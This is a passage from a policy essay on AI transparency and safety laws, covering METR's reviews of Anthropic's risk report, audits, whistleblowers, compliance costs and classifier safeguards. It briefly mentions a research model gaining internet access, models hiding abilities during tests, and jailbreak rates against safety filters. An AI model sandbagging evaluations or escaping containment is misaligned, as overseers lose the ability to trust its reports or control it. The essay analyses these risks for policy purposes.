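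Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. That reason will stop applying as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

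Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version alone would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. A reviewer working from a document the company wrote can catch bad reasoning much more easily than missing facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

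METR had much closer contact with Anthropic for its next assessment. Its staff spent over eleven weeks studying how quickly the company was improving its models, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

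But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a pilot assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, those companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access can see more, but more of what they see is commercially valuable, so less of it may be published.

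METR partly addressed this by keeping the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other evaluators should insist on the same terms. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency allows.

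METR's access also showed how much a small difference in wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence matched the company's best guess but left out how close that guess was to 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

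### Ways of looking inside

Anthropic invited METR in. Governments have other ways of checking a company, some of which work without its cooperation.

| Means | What the checker sees | What can follow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring published documents | Only what the company publishes | Publicity | Cannot detect a broken promise |
| Outside evaluators, by invitation | Whatever the company agrees to show | A public verdict, often after redactions | The company can end the arrangement |
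| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Evidence of compliance with the framework rules | A public report; possible action by the Attorney General | The company writes the framework |
| EU AI Office request | The company's answers and documents | Fines, further questions or an evaluation of the model | Officials must know what to ask |
| Whistleblower | What an employee has seen | An investigation | Someone must take the risk |
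| Penalty for misleading statements | Nothing by itself | A fine | Needs evidence from elsewhere |

An Illinois law will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The audit report must cover material deviations, internal controls, the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

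The Illinois auditor could randomly check the training log, which a public scorer cannot do. But the audit tests compliance, not safety. If a company promises to pause development "as appropriate", an auditor can hardly find that it failed to pause. People may even mistake a clean audit of a vague framework for a judgment that the model is safe.

The EU AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It first used these powers to demand information from providers on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers model testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security.

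A written request is much less thorough than an audit, but the office can send the same request to many companies at once and compare their answers. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which gives companies a reason to answer accurately. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on the models, so an engineer or customer who knows that a company's answer is false can send the office evidence.

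**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal what no outsider would think to ask about. Illinois forbids developers to punish certain employees who disclose a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who raised the concern every month. Every quarter, they must report to officers and directors, except those the complaint implicates.

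The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and California's has the same limit. An engineer who runs training jobs and sees a model reach the internet may not be covered and may have to rely on general employment law. Legislators should extend the protection to anyone at the company, including contractors, because the first person to see a problem is often not responsible for handling it.

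### Independent auditors are scarce

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and powerless if Anthropic decides to end the arrangement. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but the comparison is too favourable because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave.

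The objection about authority is stronger than the one about social ties. METR took no payment for its November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. But Anthropic still has authority over what METR publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings even after giving the evaluators equipment and office space.

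Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. Illinois will bar developers and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and regulators there may have to decide whether such a partnership counts.

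Illinois also forbids payment that depends on the result, but it lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could copy this by collecting the fees itself and assigning auditors from an approved list.

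First it would need enough auditors to fill the list. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, to examine one question at one company. Fifteen developers with four major risks each would need 60 such assessments a year, which would require about 36 specialists working 46 weeks each. The same developers would like to hire most of these specialists. Ziosi and others conclude in a Carnegie study that California will have to strengthen its evaluation system.

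More staff would not fully solve the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues that the science of auditing is less advanced than discussion of it suggests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a balance sheet against accounting rules, but an AI auditor who confirms that a company ran its tests may have no agreed standard for judging whether they were the right ones. Until such standards exist, the evidence has to be public enough for other experts to debate it.

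### Do penalties make companies promise less?

California forbids large developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own framework. The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, but not a company that claims an outside firm repeated five of its tests when the firm repeated none.

The exception covers only statements, so a company that breaks its own framework can be in violation even if it acted in good faith. Suppose one developer promises to test its safeguards every month and misses a month because a contractor fell ill. Another promises to test them "periodically" and does so once a year. The first developer is much more careful, but it is the only one that has clearly broken a promise, so its lawyer would probably recommend the second developer's vaguer wording.

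Companies already seem to think this way. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker between versions of a framework without clear justification. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Calvin, it contains nothing binding on internal use of models. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

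Amodei has a point, because a company that learns a better way to test should not have to keep using the worse one. But California already lets a company change its framework openly. Keeping the more ambitious policy in a separate document means that the state's penalty for breaking a framework does not apply to it.

Dropping the penalties would make promises worthless, so regulators should keep them and penalise vagueness too. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" gives its regulator a basis for rejecting empty commitments. Regulators could also be lenient about a lapse if the company reports and fixes it promptly, which would help the developer that missed its March deadline.

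American securities law suggests that such protection can encourage candour. In 1995, Congress gave public companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in a 2001 study that technology companies then published more sales and earnings forecasts. California's good-faith exception may do the same for estimates of risk, but it does little for promises about conduct.

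### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Even an accurate disclosure may change nothing. AI transparency laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety, but researchers have studied disclosure in other industries for decades.

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, this was a favourite example of disclosure that works.

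The grades probably did not cause the fall in illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader collected more data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so hospital admissions were likely to fall anyway. When they applied the same method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Ho had earlier found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grades gave diners almost no information.

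The Toxics Release Inventory has a better record, though it is also disputed. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the US Congress passed a law in 1986 that made American factories report how much of certain chemicals they released, but did not require them to release less. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the publicly traded companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 46% between 1988 and 1999.

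Some of that reported fall was not a real reduction in pollution. Factories have to report only if they use more than a certain amount of a chemical, so one that drops just below the threshold appears to have stopped polluting. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, the real fall would be closer to 28% than 46%. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the factories' figures with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the reported reductions. Other environmental laws also became stricter during those years, so the remaining fall cannot all be attributed to the inventory.

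Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined many disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and concluded that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice and respond to those decisions. For example, a diner who sees a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere, and an investor can sell shares in a company that tops a list of polluters.

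A bank choosing between two AI models could use the failure rates of their safeguards, and so could an insurer setting a premium, but both would need figures from the same test. If one developer's hired hackers get past its safeguards in 15% of attempts and another's in 5%, the second developer may have better safeguards or less skilled hackers. Regulators could make the numbers comparable by having one team attack every model for the same number of hours.

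The people most at risk from an AI model may have no say in which model is used. Employees whose payroll software is hacked by a model didn't choose it, so they can't punish its developer by taking their business elsewhere. A regulator has to act on the information for them, and it needs the staff to read the reports and the power to respond. Under California's law, the state can fine a developer for hiding a serious risk, but it can't stop a developer that describes the risk accurately and releases the model anyway.

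Catastrophes are too rare to show whether these laws work, so regulators should track more frequent events, such as how long companies take to detect an escape and how many attempts get past their safeguards. A falling count in California's annual summaries of safety incidents could mean that models are behaving better, or that developers are classifying fewer events as reportable, much as the factories slipped below the reporting threshold. Officials could check by comparing the reports with complaints from whistleblowers and from companies whose systems an AI agent has entered.

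## Counting the cost of managing and disclosing risk

Describing a risk usually costs much less than reducing it, but people arguing about the burden of AI laws often don't distinguish the two costs. Suppose the hypothetical company spends $20 million testing its hacking-capable model and securing the weights, then $400,000 writing up the results. An opponent of disclosure laws could say compliance costs $20.4 million, while a supporter could say $400,000.

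The cost of a law is what a company spends because of it. California requires the company to describe its tests but not to run any particular ones, so little of the $20 million is a cost of California's law. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art testing, so more of the money is a cost of the Code, but only what the company spends on tests it would otherwise have skipped.

### Who pays

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
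|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | | |
| Staff time and legal review | Engineers explain the tests and lawyers check the wording | Developer |
| Audits | An outside firm checks the training log | Developer in Illinois; donors or taxpayers when a charity or public body does the work |
| Exposed secrets | A rival learns how the company trains its models | Developer |
| **Managing risk** | | |
| Testing and security | Specialists attack copies of real networks; guards protect the servers | Developer |
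| Computing power for safeguards | A filter reads every request | Developer, then customers if prices rise |
| Harmless requests refused | A teacher cannot get a hacking exercise for a class | Customers |
| Delay | Sales start two months late | Developer and customers |
| Forgone uses | A hospital never gets to check its network with the model | Customers and the public |

Developers that must publish their methods lose some secrets, but they can also read their rivals' reports, so the losses partly cancel out across the industry. The company with the best methods still loses more than it gains.

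Forgone uses are the easiest cost to overlook because they don't appear as an expense. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A software company outside that group could not use Mythos to find the flaws in its own code. No disclosure law required the restriction, so this was a cost of managing risk rather than of disclosing it.

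### Official estimates

The official estimates for California's law cover the state's costs but not the developers'. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The committee also reported $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the same bill proposed, but that is not a cost of disclosure.

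These figures were out of date when the legislature took its final vote. Amendments had moved incident reporting from the Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the earlier estimate, which still included the cost of reviewing incident reports.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges large developers pro rata shares of the operating costs of the new office that will supervise them, but does not specify an amount. If the office costs $2 million a year, the same amount as the California Department of Justice's estimate, and five developers share the bill equally, each will pay $400,000.

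Stronger regulation costs the state far more. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed California ballot initiative for an AI safety commission that could certify companies' protection plans, delay some increases in capability and issue emergency orders. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which regulated companies would generally cover through fees, assessments and penalties. The annual assessment could reach 0.5% of a company's revenue from California.

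The European Commission estimated companies' costs when it proposed the EU AI Act in 2021. Its consultants listed the tasks the law would create, estimated the time each would take and multiplied that time by a wage. For a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's price. But legislators added the duties on general-purpose models later, so the estimate does not cover what a frontier developer would pay to meet them.

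### Estimates from language models

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that three sets of rules would take, then compared their answers with government figures. Two of the sets come from California privacy law. One requires businesses to assess the risks of handling sensitive personal data, and the other requires them to let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. The third, a federal proposal from the Biden administration, would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

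| First-year hours per company | Government | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (range for both models) | 400–580 (range for both models) |
| Opt-outs from automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Quarterly reports by AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concludes that governments systematically underestimate compliance costs. The estimates for later years support this conclusion better than the first-year estimates do. California expected risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours a year after the first year, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 hours and the other two models estimated 150 to 240. But ChatGPT's first-year estimates for the opt-out rule and the quarterly reports were mostly or entirely below the government's.

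None of this shows what companies actually spend, because the chatbots did not observe anyone doing the work. Agreement among them would prove little, since they were trained on much of the same text. Comparing the estimates with timesheets from companies that had complied would make the study far more useful. The study also does not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Why the estimates vary so much

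Small changes in the assumptions can multiply the estimate. The Commerce Department expected its rule to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and said it would apply to between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. If only five companies had to report, the figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

The total cost depends even more on the number of companies. California estimated the initial cost of its main privacy law at about $55 billion, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, but that law covers tens of thousands of businesses. If 15 frontier developers each spent $420,000 on disclosure, the total would be $6.3 million.

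The cost also depends on wages. California's economists assumed an average of $56.40 an hour for risk assessments, or $6,768 per business for 120 hours. A small company without its own specialists might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760.

Analysts also disagree about what companies would do without the law. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in 2021 that the EU AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the Commission's study, objected that he had misused their figures. The study's highest overhead, 17%, applied only to high-risk systems, a small minority of AI applications, and only to companies starting with no suitable procedures.

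Many of the cost estimates come from people with a stake in the outcome. An agency that wants to pass a rule has a reason to understate its cost, and a trade group that opposes the rule has a reason to overstate it. Business groups told the Commerce Department that an estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

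Few people check the arithmetic in cost estimates. According to Rinehart, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart's own ten-year totals also look wrong. His article gives the official cost of California's risk assessments as $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million a year after that. Over ten years, that comes to between $486 million and $765 million before discounting. He reports $4 billion to $7 billion, about nine times as much, so his estimates of hours are more reliable than his dollar totals.

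### A worked example

The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* is another AI-generated estimate, which a user of Claude published with a label calling it unverified. It concerns the RAISE Act before the legislature amended it. Claude estimated 2,100 to 2,800 hours of work in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $150 an hour, the first year would cost:

Low: 2,100 × $150 = $315,000

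High: 2,800 × $150 = $420,000

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer under the final law, this is between 0.06% and 0.08% of revenue.

The estimate has errors of its own. Its items add up to only 1,900 to 2,600 hours in the first year and 800 to 1,115 in later years. They include 500 to 650 first-year hours for audits and whistleblower protections, which the final law dropped, but leave out duties that the amendments added, such as quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

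The estimate's omissions matter more. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so Claude allowed for little more than one person. One person could draft a framework but could hardly produce anything like Anthropic's 186-page risk report, let alone run the tests behind it. The estimate excludes the costs of computing power, stronger security, exposed secrets, refused requests and late releases. It also excludes New York's fee, which at $400,000 could double the total.

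The hourly rate is also uncertain. If outside lawyers did all 2,800 hours of work at $1,000 an hour, the cost would be $2.8 million, or 0.56% of revenue. A company that already publishes a framework and system cards might need only a few hundred extra hours. A company of this size can afford even the $2.8 million, so the cost of paperwork alone is a weak argument against these laws.

### What safeguards have cost in practice

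Anthropic has published unusually clear figures for one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To train them, its researchers wrote a "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content and had a model generate many examples of each.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, described the first version, in which one filter read each request and another read the answer as the model wrote it. In a test with 10,000 automatically generated attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues, introduced a cheaper design. A very small filter checks every exchange by reading the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful filter.

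| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Added cost if running the models costs $1 billion a year | $237 million | $10 million |
| Refusals per million ordinary requests | 3,800 | 500 |

A forecast of refusals caused by safeguards, based on the 2025 figure, would have been more than 20 times too high within a year. Anthropic measured its own system, and the two refusal figures may not be fully comparable, but the improvement is too large for these limitations to explain much of it.

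The average refusal rate also does not show who gets refused. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all of those refusals go to biologists, who send 1% of requests. The filter would then wrongly refuse 5% of biologists' requests. A biologist developing a vaccine might find the model exasperating even though most customers never noticed the filter. Filters for hacking could be harder to make precise, because a security engineer testing a company's defences often asks for the same thing as a criminal.

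**Outside testing can be cheap for the developer when unsuccessful participants go unpaid.** Before publishing the first version, Anthropic invited hackers to attack a prototype. It estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this, which would have been worth more than $450,000 at $150 an hour. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, but only for an attack that got past the filters on every forbidden question, and nobody managed it. In a public challenge in February 2025, it paid winners a total of $55,000.

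Donors and taxpayers also pay for checks on developers. METR, which is funded by donations, spent about 27 person-weeks on its November assessment of Anthropic and charged the company nothing. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, that work would cost $162,000. British taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and had a budget of about £66 million in 2025–26. If Illinois's auditors examined four risks as closely as METR examined one question, their work would cost about $650,000 a year at $150 an hour, more than Claude's entire estimate for the RAISE Act.

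The cost of securing model weights is much harder to find. Developers rarely publish their security budgets, and much of that spending would also protect their customers' data and their own trade secrets.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

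Suppose that a company normally spends $5 billion a year on computing power for the work it pauses. Eleven days of that costs:

$5 billion × 11 ÷ 365 ≈ $150 million

That is more than 350 times the high estimate for the first year's paperwork in New York. It is also close to the most the pause could waste in computing power, since the company could use many of the idle chips to answer customers' requests or train smaller models. The lost time is harder to price. Some customers may switch permanently if a rival releases a better model during those 11 days, but otherwise the delay may cost very little.

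None of the disclosure laws required OpenAI to stop, so critics of such laws should not count the pause as a cost of transparency. It was a cost of managing risk, and arguably of having managed it badly earlier, since better containment might have kept the model off the internet. A law that let regulators delay increases in capability or issue emergency orders, as the proposed California ballot initiative would, could impose costs of this size.

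### Do the laws favour large companies?

A developer must write a framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. The $420,000 cost of the paperwork is 0.08% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.002% for one earning $20 billion. The smaller company's share is 40 times larger, but still small. A $10 million programme of testing and security would be a more significant expense for the smaller company, taking 2% of its revenue compared with 0.05% of the larger one's.

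Evidence from the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, gives this concern some support. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store out of the market and halved the creation of new ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect. They also found that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, as many websites dropped smaller suppliers and kept Google.

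However, the GDPR applies to companies of every size, while the most demanding duties in the American AI laws apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. When the RAISE Act was before the governor, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called it an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. Mowshowitz (2025), in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, replied that none of them would have to do anything, because the bill covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on training. He was right about direct duties, but the law could still affect start-ups that build on someone else's model, through higher prices or more refusals.

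The threshold can miss dangerous models built by small developers. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups objected that SB 53 focused on the size of the developer rather than the danger of its model. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a highly capable model with far fewer resources than its American rivals. But extending the full duties to small developers would impose the burden that business groups warn about. Legislators could reduce that burden by asking small developers of dangerous models for the test results but not the annual reviews or quarterly summaries.

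The same groups thought that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine. The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. A correction period would be reasonable for a missing contact address but a poor rule for incident reports, since a company could ignore the reporting deadline until someone caught it.

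Amendments made in response to earlier objections had already reduced the cost of complying with the bill. They removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Removing the audits also removed the bill's only requirement that an outsider check whether companies kept their promises.

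Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. The bill's sponsors likewise called its requirements minimal compared with what companies did voluntarily. If they are right, the leading developers can reuse existing work, so the law adds little cost for them and more for rivals that have published little. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support the bill as well as a safety reason. It argued openly in its letter that without the law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

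Companies can also reuse documents across states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes New York's required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. That slightly overstates the match, since New York asks for more detail, but a company can publish the more detailed version in both states. CSIS finds that laws on both sides of the Atlantic share the same core: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and safeguards.

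The laws differ mostly in other ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, says some of New York's other provisions depart markedly from California's. These include the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, registration and the regulator's fee. Illinois adds the audit. A company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere, so these rules add work more than they conflict. The EU adds more work than any state because it requires the full Model Report and covers more kinds of harm. Its AI Act also requires companies to keep documentation for ten years, according to CSIS, while the American bills generally require it for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

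A single federal law would remove some duplication, mainly in registrations, deadlines and legal advice. Even three entirely separate sets of American paperwork, at $420,000 each, would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.25% of that revenue. Preemption could save much more if Congress also blocked states from adopting expensive safety standards, but whether it should do so depends on how strong regulation ought to be.

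### Do they slow innovation?

A coalition of business and policy groups warned in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that the original RAISE Act would create "substantial obstacles to innovation". The groups objected to regulation before deployment. The final law dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so much of the warning does not apply to it.

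California's disclosure duties have applied since January 2026, and the leading developers have continued to release more capable models. This suggests that the duties have not stopped development, but it does not show whether they have slowed it slightly.

Critics have a stronger argument that these rules could lead to more burdensome ones, since legislators may find it easier to add requirements once companies have compliance departments and regulators have staff. In nuclear power, quality-control rules make plants pay a premium for ordinary materials, which *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts at 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel. AI regulation could raise costs in a similar way if states required approved equipment or methods for every model. That possibility justifies examining each new requirement carefully, but it is a weak reason to reject a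 transparency report that takes a few hundred hours.

### Automated compliance

Developers may soon hand much of their compliance work to AI. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists tasks that AI agents could take over, including running standard safety tests, searching for weaknesses in other models, compiling transparency reports, following changes in the law and corresponding with regulators. AI could not replace the guards at a data centre or shorten a legally required waiting period. Some tests, such as those that measure how much a model helps a novice, also need human participants.

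The paper proposes "automatability triggers" to stop laws from taking effect while compliance is still expensive. In its example, a law restricting the export of dangerous model weights would take effect only after an official had found an automated test to identify the models covered. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% and could cost no more than $10,000 per model, so every company would know the most it would have to pay for testing. That maximum is about a sixteenth of the price of a close human assessment at the rates used above for METR's work.

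Such a trigger would suit a rule that is costly now and not urgent. It would be dangerous for a rule against an imminent threat, as the paper acknowledges, because a model might become able to help build a weapon before anyone had automated the test for that ability. The existing disclosure laws hardly need a trigger, since complying with them is already cheap.

Automation could also make disclosures less trustworthy. A model that hides an ability during tests will not reveal it if the same model runs the tests and writes the report. Developers should keep people responsible for the main judgments and have a different company's model, or an outside evaluator, repeat some of the tests. If a 500-page report costs almost nothing to produce, companies may also send regulators more than they can read. California's estimate for its Department of Justice provided for only eight staff.

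### Savings from avoided harm and litigation

A fair account of costs also includes what developers save by managing risk. In the hypothetical company's estimate, safeguards reduce the chance of a billion-dollar attack from between 0.06% and 4.8% a year to between 0.006% and 1.9%. Comparing the two low figures and the two high figures gives the expected saving:

Low: (0.0006 − 0.00006) × $1 billion = $540,000 a year

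High: (0.048 − 0.0192) × $1 billion = $28.8 million a year

The saving could be larger, because $1 billion is the minimum damage in the scenario. The safeguards produce this saving, so disclosure contributes only if it leads the developer to improve them or potential victims to protect themselves. Most of the saving goes to those potential victims. A payroll company that avoids an attack has no reason to pay the developer, so the developer benefits mainly if it would otherwise have paid compensation or lost customers.

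These savings remain largely unproven for AI. The calculation uses invented probabilities, and developers would have to rely heavily on expert judgment to estimate real ones. Catastrophes are so rare that a company with useless safeguards could go years without one. The costs of safeguards are easier to observe than the savings, which can make safeguards look less worthwhile than they are.

Hospitals offer better evidence on litigation. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the years before and after the change. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and the typical claim was resolved about five months sooner.

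The programme may not account for all of the improvement, because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. The hospitals in the programme also apologised and paid compensation, while an AI developer could publish a report and still fight every claim. Patients usually know which hospital treated them, but a company hacked by an AI agent may not know whose model was responsible until the developer tells it. Prompt disclosure could therefore bring a developer lawsuits it would otherwise have escaped, even if disclosure saves everyone else money.

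## Why developers cannot prevent every harm

Spending more on safeguards makes harm less likely but never impossible. Bommasani and colleagues told California's policymakers that "even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent 100%" of serious harms. Research can remove some causes, such as weak filters, but others would remain even if a developer made no mistakes, because they depend on what users want, what deployers build and what competitors release.

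### The same answer can help or harm

The hypothetical company's model can find previously unknown flaws in a network. The same search helps a security team repair the flaws and a criminal break in. Bengio and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for such flaws and reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025. A developer that removed this ability from its model would take it away from defenders too. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that restricting harmful abilities tends to affect beneficial uses.

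Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer therefore gets the most protection by removing a whole field, but this also removes the parts that students and doctors need.

Developers may be unable to tell from a request whether the user is one of the few who would use the answer to cause harm. Suppose 10,000 people ask which common medicines are dangerous to take together. Of these, 9,999 are looking after a relative and one wants to poison somebody. If they all use the same words, a filter that checks only the wording must allow every request or block every request, however good it is. The developer can look at other evidence, such as the customer's earlier requests or a verified identity. But an identity check does not establish intent,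 so a nurse who intends to harm a patient would pass it.

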